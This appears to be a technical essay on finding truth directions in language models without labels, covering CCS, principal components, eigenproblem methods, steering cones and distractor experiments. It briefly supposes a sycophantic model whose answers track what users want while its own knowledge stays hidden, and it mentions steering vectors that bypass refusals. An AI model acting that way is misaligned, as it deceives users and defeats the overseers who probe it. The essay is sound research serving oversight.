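Recursive CCS requires each new direction to be orthogonal to the earlier ones, but the scores along those directions can still be correlated. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds orthogonal directions whose scores are uncorrelated, so its list of directions is closer to what Burns proposed than Roger's was. The first direction is the one along which the data vary most, the second is the direction of greatest variance orthogonal to the first, and so on. The top principal component method keeps only the first direction for the differences x+ - x-, but the same calculation gives the rest.

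### Why principal components don't repeat a feature

Principal components are eigenvectors of the covariance matrix Σ, which means that multiplying one by Σ changes its length but not its direction. If v1 and v2 are two components and λ2 is the variance along v2, the covariance between their scores is:

v1·Σv2 = λ2(v1·v2) = 0

Mennen's suggestion of removing Σw instead of w makes no difference for a principal component, because the two directions are the same.

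Suppose the two-coordinate example now describes the differences x+ - x-, with (1, 1) when the answer is yes and (-1, -1) when it is no, plus the same noise. The first principal component is the diagonal, which has a variance of 2.25 and classifies the answers with 99.8 percent accuracy. The second has a variance of 0.25 and is no better than chance. A recursive search that started with the horizontal probe would find two accurate directions in the same data. With twenty such coordinates, the search could find twenty accurate directions, while PCA would still find only one.

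This follows from a general limit on uncorrelated scores. Their squared correlations with any labeling add up to at most 1. If scores are normally distributed within each of two equally large classes, an accuracy of 91 percent corresponds to a squared correlation of about 0.64, so two uncorrelated probes can't both be that accurate. Twenty would need a total of 12.8, so Roger's twenty probes almost certainly have correlated scores. This fits Burns's view that they are near-duplicates but doesn't prove it, since truth and common opinion are also correlated.

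PCA can also do the opposite and merge correlated features. Suppose the first number tracks truth, the second tracks common opinion, and the two disagree on 4.4 percent of questions. The first component is the sum of the two numbers and is 97.6 percent accurate. The second is their difference, which is centred on zero for ordinary questions and is large only for misconceptions. It is 52 percent accurate over all questions, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy would dismiss it as noise, although it is the direction that distinguishes truth from opinion.

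### How much of CCS's accuracy PCA recovers

Scott Emmons (2023), in *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search (CCS)*, argued that the contrast pairs matter much more than CCS's loss. He pointed out that in the results of Burns and colleagues, the top principal component reached 97 percent of CCS's accuracy. A related method, which looks for a direction that separates the differences into two clusters, reached 98 percent.

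Emmons quoted an accuracy of 69.2 percent for the top component, but another version of the paper gives 70.1. Guessing scores 50 percent, so comparing how far each method gets above 50 is more informative. By that measure, the top component achieves 91 or 95 percent of CCS's gain, depending on the version. Results also differ between models, which the average doesn't show. The top component scored 3.6 points higher than CCS on RoBERTa and 12.3 points lower on T0. Burns and colleagues left T0 out of the average because its training had included nine of the ten datasets.

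Emmons also explained why PCA does so well, crediting Nora Belrose with the derivation. Write s+ and s- for the scores w·x+ and w·x-. Both average zero after normalization, so the variance of their difference is:

average of (s+² + s-²) - 2 × average of (s+ × s-)

The first term is large when the scores are far from zero, which is roughly what the confidence loss rewards. The second term raises the total when the two scores have opposite signs, as consistency requires. PCA therefore favours both properties without using probabilities. The result shows that CCS's particular loss adds little, but consistency may still matter.

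Emmons suspected that the remaining gap might come from the offset b, which CCS learns and PCA lacks. But the offset cancels when a linear probe compares the two members of a pair, so it could affect the gap only by changing the direction CCS learns.

### The confidence term and high-variance directions

Schouten and Bloem examined why CCS needs its confidence loss. The loss was originally meant to exclude a probe that returns 0.5 for every text. A linear probe without an offset can do this by having zero weights or by pointing in a direction in which the training data don't vary. Schouten and Bloem prevented both and trained with the consistency loss alone. Accuracy on five datasets was between 58 and 74 percent, compared with 87 to 100 percent for full CCS, so the confidence loss must do more than exclude this constant probe.

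As the seed experiments suggested, directions with a small but nonzero variance also look consistent. On one such direction, scores of 0.02 and 0.01 give probabilities that sum to 1.0075, although both texts are on the same side of the boundary. On a direction with larger variance, scores of 2 and -1.5 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.18, which sum to 1.06. This direction separates the pair far better, yet its consistency loss is about seventy times larger.

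To check that the confidence loss favours high-variance directions, Schouten and Bloem measured how much of each probe's direction lay among the first few principal components of the activations on IMDB reviews. The share was almost zero for probes trained with only the consistency loss. Adding the confidence loss raised it, and probes trained with only the confidence loss had an average cosine similarity of over 0.5 with the first component.

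This helps CCS when truth is salient, but it pulls the probe towards high-variance directions even when truth is not salient. Schouten and Bloem therefore proposed measuring consistency relative to variance, meaning that the sum s+ + s- should vary little compared with the scores themselves.

### Consistency as an eigenproblem

The difference version of their method subtracts one variance from the other. Put the normalized yes activations in a matrix X+ and the no activations in a matrix X-, with one row per question, and let C = X+ + X-. The eigenproblem is:

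(CᵀC - X+ᵀX+ - X-ᵀX-)v = λv

Expanding CᵀC cancels the terms that involve only one member of each pair:

(X+ᵀX- + X-ᵀX+)v = λv

For a direction v of length one, λ equals twice the sum of s+ × s- over all pairs. The best direction has the most negative λ, because its paired scores are the most strongly opposed. Starting from the differences x+ - x- gives the same eigenvectors but reverses the signs of the eigenvalues, so the best direction has the largest eigenvalue and comes first.

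Three made-up directions show how this differs from PCA:

| Direction | Scores within a pair | Variance of s+ - s- (PCA) | -2 × average of s+ × s- (difference version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 and -1, in either order | 4 | 2 |
| Noise | Unrelated, each with variance 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Shared topic | Equal, each with variance 4 | 0 | -8 |

PCA ranks the noise first, while the difference version ranks truth first.

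A standard calculation gives all the eigenvectors at once without a random start, although the sign of each direction is still arbitrary. Schouten and Bloem's method matched the accuracy of CCS to within about a point where CCS gave the same accuracy from every seed. Where CCS varied between seeds, their method scored between the worst and best CCS runs.

Disagreement between CCS runs can indicate that several features compete. The eigenproblem gives the same direction every time, even when several features fit, but its eigenvalues can also reveal competing features. If the first eigenvalue is much larger than the rest, the pairs isolate one feature. This was the case for Amazon reviews. On COPA, two eigenvalues stood out, and on SNLI they declined gradually. In general, the eigenvalues were more evenly spread on the datasets where CCS was unreliable.

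A large first eigenvalue doesn't show which feature produced it, and its size still depends on that feature's salience. A perfectly consistent feature with scores of 0.1 and -0.1 contributes only a hundredth as much as one with scores of 1 and -1. Schouten and Bloem's ratio version avoids this dependence by dividing the variance of the sums by the variance of the scores. But on small datasets, many linear probes can make the sums exactly zero. With 500 pairs in 4,096 dimensions, a 499-dimensional space of directions typically has a ratio of zero, so the method needs more data or regularization.

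Only PCA on the differences guarantees both orthogonal directions and uncorrelated scores across repeats. The difference version guarantees only that the directions are orthogonal, and the ratio version guarantees only that the scores are uncorrelated.

*Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* had already proposed a loss that connects these methods. For a weight vector of length one, it minimizes:

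λ × average of (s+ + s-)² - (1 - λ) × average of (s+ - s-)²

Here λ is an adjustable parameter between 0 and 1. At 0, the loss gives the top principal component, and at 0.5 it gives the difference version. With the most accurate choice of λ, this loss averaged 75.6 percent accuracy, compared with 71.1 percent for CCS, but choosing λ required labels.

### VINC-S and the value of consistency

*VINC-S* (EleutherAI, 2024) describes a broader eigenproblem that adds up four terms with adjustable weights: the variance of the scores, the opposition within pairs, the agreement between paraphrases, and the distance between the means of labelled true and false statements. Weighting the first two equally and dropping the others gives the top principal component method. Using only the opposition term gives the difference version.

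The team tested the method on models fine-tuned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. They trained probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on harder questions with Bob. They measured the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. With one style of prompt, the method's best settings averaged 0.648 over all layers, compared with 0.63 for the difference between the labelled means and 0.611 for the top principal component.

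EleutherAI's best settings included variance but gave no weight to opposition within pairs. Giving opposition weight made results worse on average across layers. This fits poorly with a method built on consistency, but the differences were small, and EleutherAI called the project's empirical side largely unsuccessful. The contrast pairs also ended in an answer, unlike the text used for fine-tuning, so the models may have represented them unusually.

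### Accuracy of the first five components

Schouten and Bloem measured the accuracy of each of the first five principal components of the differences, using layer 16 of Llama-2-7b. These are some of their results, in percent:

| Dataset | Token | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Answer | 94 | 47 | 51 | 50 | 54 |
| Amazon | Full stop | 53 | 92 | 49 | 54 | 50 |
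| Cities and countries | Full stop | 51 | 97 | 58 | 46 | 59 |
| Number comparisons | Full stop | 56 | 52 | 56 | 94 | 55 |
| COPA | Answer | 54 | 71 | 52 | 60 | 50 |
| SNLI | Answer | 77 | 59 | 77 | 60 | 56 |
| RTE | Answer | 49 | 68 | 60 | 53 | 58 |

In each of the first four rows, one component is over 90 percent accurate and the others are within 10 points of chance. Roger found twenty accurate probes, but we would expect this difference if his search kept finding the same feature. He used different models, though, so a direct test would require running both methods on the same activations.

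The accurate component isn't always the first. At the full stop, it is second for the cities and the Amazon reviews and fourth for the number comparisons. On the same activations, the first eigenvector of the difference version is 93 to 99 percent accurate. The components that PCA ranks above the accurate one must therefore vary mostly in ways that don't move the two members of a pair in opposite directions, like the noise in the made-up example. Picking the right one of five components takes 2.3 bits, plus one for the sign, which is close to what Burns had in mind.

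The two SNLI components with 77 percent accuracy may be parts of a single truth-like feature. If their scores are normally distributed, each has a squared correlation with truth of about 0.35. Because the scores are uncorrelated, these add up to about 0.71, and the best combination of the two would be about 94 percent accurate. Some CCS runs on SNLI reached 86 to 90 percent, more than either component alone, which is consistent with a feature that combines them.

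PCA can split a feature in this way when two unrelated features have similar variances. If the variances are equal, any two perpendicular directions in the plane of the two features are valid principal components, and small random variations in the data determine which ones PCA returns. A component halfway between truth and an unrelated feature is right when the two agree and close to guessing when they don't, so it is about 75 percent accurate. The perpendicular component in the same plane is equally accurate.

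### Sentiment and truth in COPA

Sentiment and truth are competing features in COPA, and the first eigenvector of Schouten and Bloem's difference version tracks sentiment. In one question, the premise is that a host served dinner to his guests, and the task is to choose the more likely effect. On this eigenvector, the guests going hungry scored 3.2 and the guests being gracious scored -2.3. Sentiment passes the negation test on such questions because only one option is unpleasant.

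The sentiment direction fails on questions without an emotional contrast. For the premise that someone pushed the gas pedal, the car accelerating scored 0.04 and the car door opening scored 0.33. Sentiment can still rank first because the eigenvalue adds up products of scores. A pair with scores of 3 and -3 contributes 18, while a pair with scores of 1 and -1 contributes 2, so one strongly emotional question outweighs eight moderate ones. A researcher could check for this without labels by counting the pairs with clearly opposite scores. A truth direction should produce opposite scores on nearly every question the model understands.

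The second eigenvector, which is 70 percent accurate, probably tracks truth. COPA therefore has at least two candidates by Schouten and Bloem's measure, and the wrong one comes first. An overseer could rule out sentiment by knowing the answers to a few questions where the more likely outcome was pleasant and a few where it was unpleasant.

### Truth and polarity in a shared subspace

Sometimes several directions are all related to truth. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, investigated why probes trained with labels on affirmative statements often fail on negated ones. They approximated each activation as:

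a = μ + τ·tG + τ·p·tP

Here μ is the average activation for the statement's topic and form, τ is 1 for a true statement and -1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and -1 for a negated one. The vector tG is a general truth direction, while the effect of tP reverses when the statement contains "not". A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns a mixture of the two. The signs of the readings are:

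| Statement | tG | tP | Polarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | + | + | + |
| Paris is in Japan | - | - | + |
| Paris is not in France | - | + | - |
| Paris is not in Japan | + | - | - |

In effect, tP tracks whether the statement would be true without the "not".

Bürger and colleagues counted dimensions by averaging the activations of true and false statements separately within each dataset, then running PCA on the averages. In Llama 3 8B, the first two components accounted for over 60 percent of the variance. The first had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with tG, and the second had one of 0.97 with tP. Adding statements with "and" or "or", or translations into German, produced no clear third component. They found a similar plane in models from the Gemma, Mistral and Llama 2 families.

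The averaging uses labels and removes everything that doesn't differ between true and false statements on average, so the result is not a count of truth-like features. A feature for common opinion would mostly merge with truth. Bürger and colleagues claim only that there are at least two dimensions. After they removed both directions, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, although it didn't work on other topics.

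Schouten and Bloem reproduced the result with their eigenproblem on Llama-2-7b. For each city, they used all four kinds of statement in the table and looked for directions along which the four activations cancel when added together. The first eigenvector separated true statements from false ones, the second separated statements by whether they would be true without the "not", and the third separated affirmative statements from negated ones. They found three partly because of the design, since there are exactly three ways to split four statements into two pairs and each eigenvector matches one of them.

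The contrast pairs determine whether these directions count as one candidate or several. If every pair compares two affirmative statements, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan", tG and tP give the same answers, so they count as one candidate. If every pair compares a statement with its negation, tP has the same sign on both statements and fails the consistency test. The polarity direction passes, but it reflects only the wording, which normalization is meant to remove. Only tG passes for both kinds of pair and still gives informative answers, so although the three orthogonal directions are functionally different, tG is the only candidate for truth in general.

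Even when only one candidate survives, it can still be hard to find. Bürger and colleagues trained CCS on pairs made by adding "not" and tested it on new topics. Its accuracy averaged 84.8 percent over 20 training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points, compared with 94.6 percent for a standard probe trained with labels.

### What the contrast pairs leave out

The component accuracies come from one layer of one model released in 2023, and every dataset offers only two answers. A list of five components also misses any rival feature with lower variance than those five. Several components could be combined instead of choosing one, but Canavan and colleagues found that no technique they tested, including ensembling, was reliable across their challenges.

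The number of large eigenvalues also depends on the contrast pairs as much as on the model. If the two statements in each pair differ in an unintended way, that difference adds a feature, as sentiment does in COPA. Features that agree on nearly all the data appear as one, as truth and common opinion do in the cities data.

In the example with one number for truth and one for common opinion, the difference version has eigenvalues of about 3.8 and 0.2 per pair when 4.4 percent of the questions are misconceptions, assuming scores of 1 and -1 before noise. If half the questions were misconceptions, both eigenvalues would be 2. The model would be the same, but the second feature would be obvious. The eigenvectors might still mix truth and opinion, so the researcher would know there were two features but might not yet have a separate probe for each.

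## Orthogonal directions that change what the model says

The searches described so far accept a direction if it separates true statements from false ones, but the direction may have no effect on the model's output. Some researchers therefore keep a direction only if changing the activation along it while the model runs changes the model's answers. They either add a multiple of the direction to the activation (steering) or remove the activation's component along it (ablation).

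An accurate direction can fail this test. Ying and colleagues steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,024 factual questions and measured how strongly it preferred the right answer to a wrong one of the same type. Most directions specific to one kind of truth raised this preference slightly, and on average the odds of the right answer rose by about 5 percent, but the general truth direction lowered the odds by about 7 percent. One explanation they offer is that the general direction is a mixture of specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence the output.

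### Cones of refusal directions

The search for truth directions that pass this test adapts a method from research on refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for directions that control whether a chat model declines a harmful request. The usual choice is the difference in means between harmful and harmless requests. They instead started from a random vector and used gradient descent to adjust it until it had three effects:

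- Adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests.
- Ablating it makes the model answer harmful requests.
- Ablating it leaves the answers to harmless requests unchanged.

To find several directions, they trained a set of orthogonal unit vectors b1, ..., bn together. They required the same effects from every combination λ1b1 + ... + λnbn with no negative coefficients. These combinations form a cone, which for two vectors is the quarter-plane between them. They excluded negative coefficients because subtracting a refusal direction would weaken refusal.

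They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. As the number of dimensions grew, the weakest directions in a cone became less effective, especially in smaller models.

### Truth cones in five models

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, applied the method to simple statements about cities, chemical symbols and animal classes. They asked each model to answer "Yes" if a statement was true and "No" if it was false, and used the answers as labels. These labels were almost always correct. Adding a direction had to turn "No" into "Yes" on false statements, and ablating it had to turn "Yes" into "No" on true ones. Replies to unrelated instructions had to stay the same.

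They then sampled 64 directions from each cone and measured the share of correct answers that became wrong after ablation. These are the averages, in percent:

| Model | 1 dimension | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Largest cone at 90% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 | 5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 | 1 |
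| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 | 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 | 2 |

The 90 percent threshold is only for illustration, since Yu and colleagues didn't set one. They also didn't try more than five dimensions, so the three larger models may have bigger cones. Some of the lower figures are probably due to an imperfect search. A five-dimensional cone contains four-dimensional ones, so if nearly every direction in the 14B model's largest cone works, some four-dimensional cone inside it should do better than 91.2 percent.

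To check for side effects, they measured how much ablation changed the models' output probabilities on 200 unrelated instructions, such as requests to summarize or rewrite a text. The average KL divergence (which is zero when nothing changes) was between 0.026 and 0.045 in the four models they list, below the limit of 0.1 they had set. They also looked for cones for sentiment and toxicity and found none, so the method doesn't produce a cone for every concept. For toxicity, though, they couldn't find even a single working direction to start from.

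Yu and colleagues also compared their basis vectors with the difference-in-means direction for truth. Every vector after the first had a cosine of about 10^-9 with that direction. They took this as evidence that these vectors capture additional structure, but even random directions would almost never have a cosine this close to zero. The procedure probably forced the vectors to be orthogonal to the difference in means. If so, the cosines aren't evidence about the model.

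### Truth or a tendency to say yes

In these tests, adding a direction should always produce "Yes" and ablating it should always produce "No". A direction that makes the model more likely to say yes to any question would pass. Using "true" and "false" as the answers made no significant difference, and models free to use any word sometimes replied "Sí" or "Nein". So the directions don't depend on one English word, but they may control agreement rather than truth. The check on unrelated instructions wouldn't reveal this, because a request for a summary doesn't need a yes-or-no answer.

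Asking the model whether a statement is false can distinguish a truth direction from a yes-saying direction. For "Paris is in Japan", the correct answer is "Yes". Adding a truth direction should change the model's answer to "No", while adding a yes-saying direction should leave it as "Yes". *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a related control, comparing how much steering changes the probability of correct words with how much it changes the probability of random words. It counts only the difference as an effect on truth.

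### A five-dimensional cone from one truth feature

Even if the cones do control truth, five dimensions don't imply five features. Suppose a model has a single truth direction. The activation's component along it is 1 for true statements and -1 for false ones, and the model says "Yes" if this component is positive. Suppose also that every activation has a component of 10 along a second direction, orthogonal to the first. We can choose five orthogonal unit vectors that each have a cosine of about 0.32 with both directions.

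Adding four units of any of these vectors raises the truth component of a false statement from -1 to about 0.3, so the model outputs "Yes". Ablating any of them lowers the component from 1 to -0.1 for a true statement and from -1 to -1.9 for a false one, so the model outputs "No" to everything. Non-negative combinations of the vectors have larger cosines with both directions, so they work at least as well. This model would score 100 percent on a five-dimensional cone even though it has only one truth feature.

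In this example, the basis vectors are the weakest directions in the cone. Wollschläger and colleagues likewise report that the basis vectors tend to fail first.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) notes that successfully removing one direction doesn't show whether a mechanism has one dimension or eight. To narrow down the number, it uses distributed alignment search, which looks for a subspace of a chosen size that carries the causal effect. In five models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2-7B, the effect was strongest with one to five dimensions. This is better evidence of the mechanism's size than the size of a cone is, although it covers only one layer.

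### Orthogonal directions that affect each other

Wollschläger and colleagues also asked whether orthogonal refusal directions work through separate mechanisms. They trained a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference in means, then ablated each direction in turn. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating either one weakened the signal along the other in later layers.

Ablating one direction can change a later reading along an orthogonal direction. Suppose an activation is (1, 1) and the next layer adds the first number to the second, giving (1, 2). If we ablate the first direction before that layer, the activation becomes (0, 1) and the layer adds 0. The reading along the second direction is then 1 instead of 2.

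Wollschläger and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions meet it if ablating either one leaves the other's reading unchanged, where the reading is the cosine between the activation and the direction at each layer. By penalizing changes in these readings during training, they found several nearly independent refusal directions, although later ones were generally less effective. Ablating several together worked better than ablating one, and in Gemma 2 2B ablating four or more worked better than ablating the difference-in-means direction. They concluded that refusal depends on several independent mechanisms.

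But representationally independent directions can still feed into a single decision. Suppose the activation is (1, 1, 0), the next layer adds the first two numbers to the third, and the model's answer depends on the third. Ablating either of the first two numbers doesn't change the other, so their directions are independent. The third number is 2 with no ablation, 1 after ablating either direction and 0 after ablating both. Ablating both has a larger effect, as it did in Gemma, but the model still makes only one decision. Yu and colleagues required their truth directions only to be orthogonal, so we don't know whether they are even representationally independent.

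### More than 800 directions for writing code

In an earlier search, described in *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, Jacob G-W (2024) found far more orthogonal directions for a different behaviour. He used a Qwen model whose activations have 2,048 dimensions, and started with a vector that made the model answer in Python code when he added it at layer 8. He then trained a second vector, orthogonal to the first, to produce the same average activation at layer 16. He repeated this many times, keeping each new vector orthogonal to all the earlier ones. Most of the first 800 or so vectors made the model write code, while later ones mostly led to refusals or to answers it would normally refuse to give.

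He suggested that the model might store common features redundantly, but doubted that it would need 800 copies. He also considered that the vectors might push the model into states that don't normally occur. The original vector had a length of 7. The new ones had lengths of around 20, and they stopped making the model produce code when he shortened them to 7. But the new vectors worked on several kinds of prompt, which he took as evidence against this explanation.

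A commenter suggested that all the vectors might share a small component along one true "code" direction. The squared cosines between orthogonal directions and any single direction add up to at most 1, so for 800 vectors the typical cosine is at most 1/√800, or 0.035. Random directions in this space have a typical cosine of 0.022. If a cosine of 0.035 were enough to produce code, about one in 18 random vectors of the same length should produce it too. This could be tested, and if random vectors rarely produce code, the effect can't come from a shared linear component alone.

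Averaging 20 orthogonal vectors of equal length divides the length by √20, so the average of the first 20 vectors was too short to work and produced a refusal. When Jacob G-W scaled the averages back up, they produced code again, so the vectors can be combined. Another commenter found that the coding vectors led to nearly parallel activations at layer 16, as the training had required. Many different changes at layer 8 can therefore lead to much the same state later in the model.

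Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue more generally that observing a model's behaviour isn't enough to identify a unique steering direction, because many directions have no effect on later layers. They added random orthogonal vectors to steering vectors for five traits, including truthfulness, and automatic classifiers detected little difference in the output. This shows that the additions did little harm, but it doesn't show that an orthogonal vector can steer the model by itself. The additions weren't always negligible, either. In Qwen, adding a vector as long as the original truthfulness vector changed the next-word scores by 118 units, compared with 113 for the original steering.

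### Fewer effective probes in Truth Forest

*Truth Forest*, the 2023 study that trained orthogonal probes with labels, also used the probes' directions for steering. Chen and colleagues combined three directions in each selected attention head into one vector, giving each later direction about 37 percent of the weight of the one before. If the directions are exactly orthogonal, this vector is only 21 degrees from the first direction, so the experiment doesn't show that the second and third directions work by themselves.

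Adding orthogonal directions helped only a little. Chen and colleagues scored LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA by multiplying the share of true answers by the share of informative ones. Their full method raised this score from 29.6 to 50.2 percent. Most of the gain came from training the probes on answers cut off at random points, which raised the score to 49.7 percent without the orthogonal directions. In a separate comparison, the score rose from 37.2 percent with one direction to 41.1 percent with three, then fell to 37.5 percent with six.

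They also found that a stronger orthogonality penalty left fewer effective probes. Recursive CCS, by contrast, found twenty accurate probes that were exactly orthogonal. One possible reason is that each attention head in LLaMA-7B outputs only 128 numbers, while the activations Roger used had at least 1,024.

### Redundant control and rival opinions

The search for truth cones can't find directions that give different answers from one another on its own data, because every direction has to push all false statements towards "Yes" and all true statements towards "No". A direction that changed only the answers about common misconceptions would have a high loss. A five-dimensional cone is therefore evidence of several ways to change the same answers, rather than of five different ways to divide statements into true and false.

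A researcher could look for rival opinions by steering along each basis vector on questions where truth and common belief differ, and recording which answers change. Yu and colleagues suggest their vectors may correspond to things like certainty or subject matter, but haven't yet found meaningful labels for them.

Requiring a direction to change the output may also exclude the unexpressed knowledge that Burns and colleagues were looking for. Suppose a model's answers match whatever its users want to hear. The direction that controls those answers might then track what users believe, while the model's own knowledge lies along a direction that has no effect on the output. The intervention test would accept the direction that tracks users' beliefs and reject the one that carries the model's knowledge.

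## Planted words and invented characters

Farquhar and colleagues directly tested what label-free probes learn by adding a known rival to truth to the data and checking which of the two the probes tracked. In three experiments, the rivals were random words, a character's stated opinion, and a character's opinion that the model had to infer. Each experiment compared a default prompt with one that contained the rival.

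Farquhar and colleagues used Chinchilla, the 11-billion-parameter model T5, and a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. In each setting they trained 50 CCS probes from different random starts and reported all of them, not only the one with the lowest loss. They also ran the top principal component method and k-means with 50 seeds each. K-means here divides the differences x+ - x- into two groups, each around its own centre. They plotted the probes' accuracies instead of counting how many probes learned each feature, so the shares are approximate.

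### Banana and shed

In the first experiment, the default text consists of a film review, a question about its sentiment and the answer "positive" or "negative". The modified version adds "Banana" after the answer in a random half of the questions and "Shed" in the other half. Both members of a contrast pair get the same word. Since the words are unrelated to the reviews, a probe that tracks them is right about the sentiment only half the time.

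On Chinchilla, all three methods classified sentiment well with the default prompt, but their accuracy fell to about 50 percent with the planted words. The top principal component and k-means instead identified the planted word with high accuracy. Many CCS runs identified the word with 100 percent accuracy, while the rest found neither the word nor the sentiment. Some of these runs may have failed, but they could also have learned a third feature that combines the two. A probe that outputs "positive" for good reviews with "Banana" and bad reviews with "Shed" would be 50 percent accurate on both the word and the sentiment.

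The effect depended on the dataset and the model. On DBpedia, where the task is to choose a short encyclopedia text's topic, the correct choice lay along Chinchilla's first principal component and the planted word along its second. The top component and k-means therefore still found the correct choice, while CCS sometimes found the correct choice and sometimes the planted word. On film reviews, T5's results were much like Chinchilla's, but with lower accuracy. On DBpedia, T5's label-free probes were near chance, even though a probe trained with labels solved the task. The instruction-trained T5 was less affected by the planted words, but its CCS runs still differed in what they found.

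### How a planted word passes the negation test

A probe that only detects "Banana" gives both members of a pair the same probability, so it fails the consistency test. To pass, it has to combine the word with the ending. Let y be +1 if the text says "positive" and -1 if it says "negative", and let b be +1 for "Banana" and -1 for "Shed":

| Text ends in | Ending y | Word b | Product yb |
|---|---|---|---|
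| positive. Banana | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| negative. Banana | -1 | +1 | -1 |
| positive. Shed | +1 | -1 | -1 |
| negative. Shed | -1 | -1 | +1 |

The product yb has opposite signs in the two members of each pair, as consistency requires. It is -1 when exactly one of y and b is +1, so it is a version of exclusive-or (XOR). A probe that reads yb assigns a high probability to the "positive" text if the word is "Banana" and to the "negative" text if the word is "Shed". Its averaged answer is therefore "positive" for every "Banana" question and "negative" for every "Shed" question. This illustrates the theorem that any labeling can have a perfect loss.

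Normalization removes y but not yb. The "positive" texts all have y = +1, so subtracting their mean removes y. But half of them have yb = +1 and half have yb = -1, so the mean of yb is already zero and the subtraction changes nothing. A planted word is most distracting when it divides the data evenly, because an uneven split reduces the variance of yb. If nine in ten texts ended in "Banana", the mean of yb over the positive texts would be 0.8, and subtracting it would leave values of 0.2 and -1.8. The two members of each pair would still have opposite signs, but the variance would fall from 1 to 0.36.

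Truth is also a product involving y. If s is +1 for a good review and -1 for a bad one, a text is true when its ending matches the review, which is when ys = +1. A normalization step that removed every product involving y would remove truth along with the planted word.

### Do models store exclusive-ors?

A linear probe can read yb only if the model stores it separately. If an activation contained only y and b, the four kinds of text would form the corners of a square, and no straight line can separate one diagonal pair of corners from the other. Sam Marks doubted that a model would store a combination it has no use for. Rohin Shah, one of Farquhar's co-authors, replied that a model that represents two features linearly will also represent their exclusive-or linearly, even when the exclusive-or has no obvious use. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Marks (2024)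 reports experiments he ran to disprove Shah's claim and concludes that the claim is correct.

Marks used statements about the locations of cities, together with their negations, and put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. He then used labels to train probes on layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B. One probe had to detect the exclusive-or of "Alice" and "not", meaning that exactly one of them appeared in the text, which doesn't help predict what comes next. Every exclusive-or probe he tried was perfect or nearly perfect on held-out statements. He also subtracted separate means from the negated and the ordinary statements, much as CCS does for yes and no texts. After that, no linear probe could detect "not", but a probe could still detect the exclusive-or of "not" and "Alice".

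The result puzzled Marks because it seemed to imply that linear probes should generalize badly, yet a truth probe trained on Alice's statements worked well on Bob's. If every training statement starts with "Alice:", truth and the exclusive-or of truth and "Alice" fit the labels equally well. A probe that relied equally on both would drop to 50 percent accuracy on Bob's statements. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the model probably represents such combinations much more weakly than the basic features, either because they are less useful or because they are side effects of other computations. The one replication attempt in the discussion fits this view. A commenter using a different model and Amazon reviews could detect the name and the sentiment with over 90 percent accuracy, but the exclusive-or of the two with at most 75 percent.

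The number of candidates depends heavily on how many properties the model combines with the ending. Suppose the questions in a dataset have 100 yes-or-no properties, such as their topic, their length or a planted word, and each property is the same in both members of a pair. If the model combines the ending with every possible set of properties, there are about 2^100 candidates, and choosing one takes 100 bits. If it combines the ending with only one property at a time, there are 100 candidates, and choosing one takes 6.6 bits, which is within Burns's standard of 10 bits. Marks similarly thought researchers might be able to handle features like "true according to Alice", but not arbitrary combinations of other features. The DeepMind team member expected combinations of three or more features to be much rarer than pairs, though neither of them measured this.

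### Alice states her opinion

In the second experiment, the prompt introduces Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. After the review, the prompt says that Alice thinks the review is positive or negative, chosen at random. It then asks for the model's own view and ends with either "positive" or "negative".

On Chinchilla, all three methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's sentiment poorly. The CCS runs no longer split, so CCS learned her opinion more reliably than it had learned the planted words. Mentioning Alice's view once had a clear effect on Chinchilla and the original T5. For the instruction-trained T5, Farquhar and colleagues had to state it five times, and even then some CCS runs didn't learn it.

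Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may only detect whether the word at the end matches the word that followed Alice's name. This would explain the result more simply than the idea that probes pick up other people's beliefs. If a is +1 when Alice says "positive" and -1 when she says "negative", the probe would be detecting ya, which works exactly like yb. A model can compute this by comparing two words, without representing what Alice believes.

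A plot of Chinchilla's activations along the first three principal components shows two large groups separated by Alice's opinion, each of which divides further into good and bad reviews. Alice's opinion had therefore become the most prominent feature without erasing the review's sentiment.

### Alice's opinion is only implied

The third experiment uses DBpedia, and its prompt starts with three worked examples in which Alice chooses between two topics. In the default version she is always right. In the modified version she is right about an album but wrong about two companies, and the prompt explains that she opposes capitalism and avoids the answer "company". Both versions end with a new text that Alice hasn't yet classified. To predict her answer in the modified version, the model has to do more than match words. It has to work out the right topic and reverse the choice if the topic is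 a company.

Half the test questions were about companies, and Farquhar and colleagues used only the other half to decide which side of each probe meant "true". A probe that follows Alice is right about all the other topics and wrong about every company, so it scores 50 percent overall in either orientation and would have looked like a failed run under the usual scoring.

On Chinchilla, Farquhar and colleagues found that almost half of the 50 CCS probes gave Alice's answers about companies, while the others mostly gave the correct ones. Accuracy on other topics stayed high, so the probes that gave Alice's answers hadn't simply failed. The top principal component and k-means also mostly gave the correct answers for companies. But the activations formed four clusters, which a method could split either by the correct choice or by whether the topic was a company.

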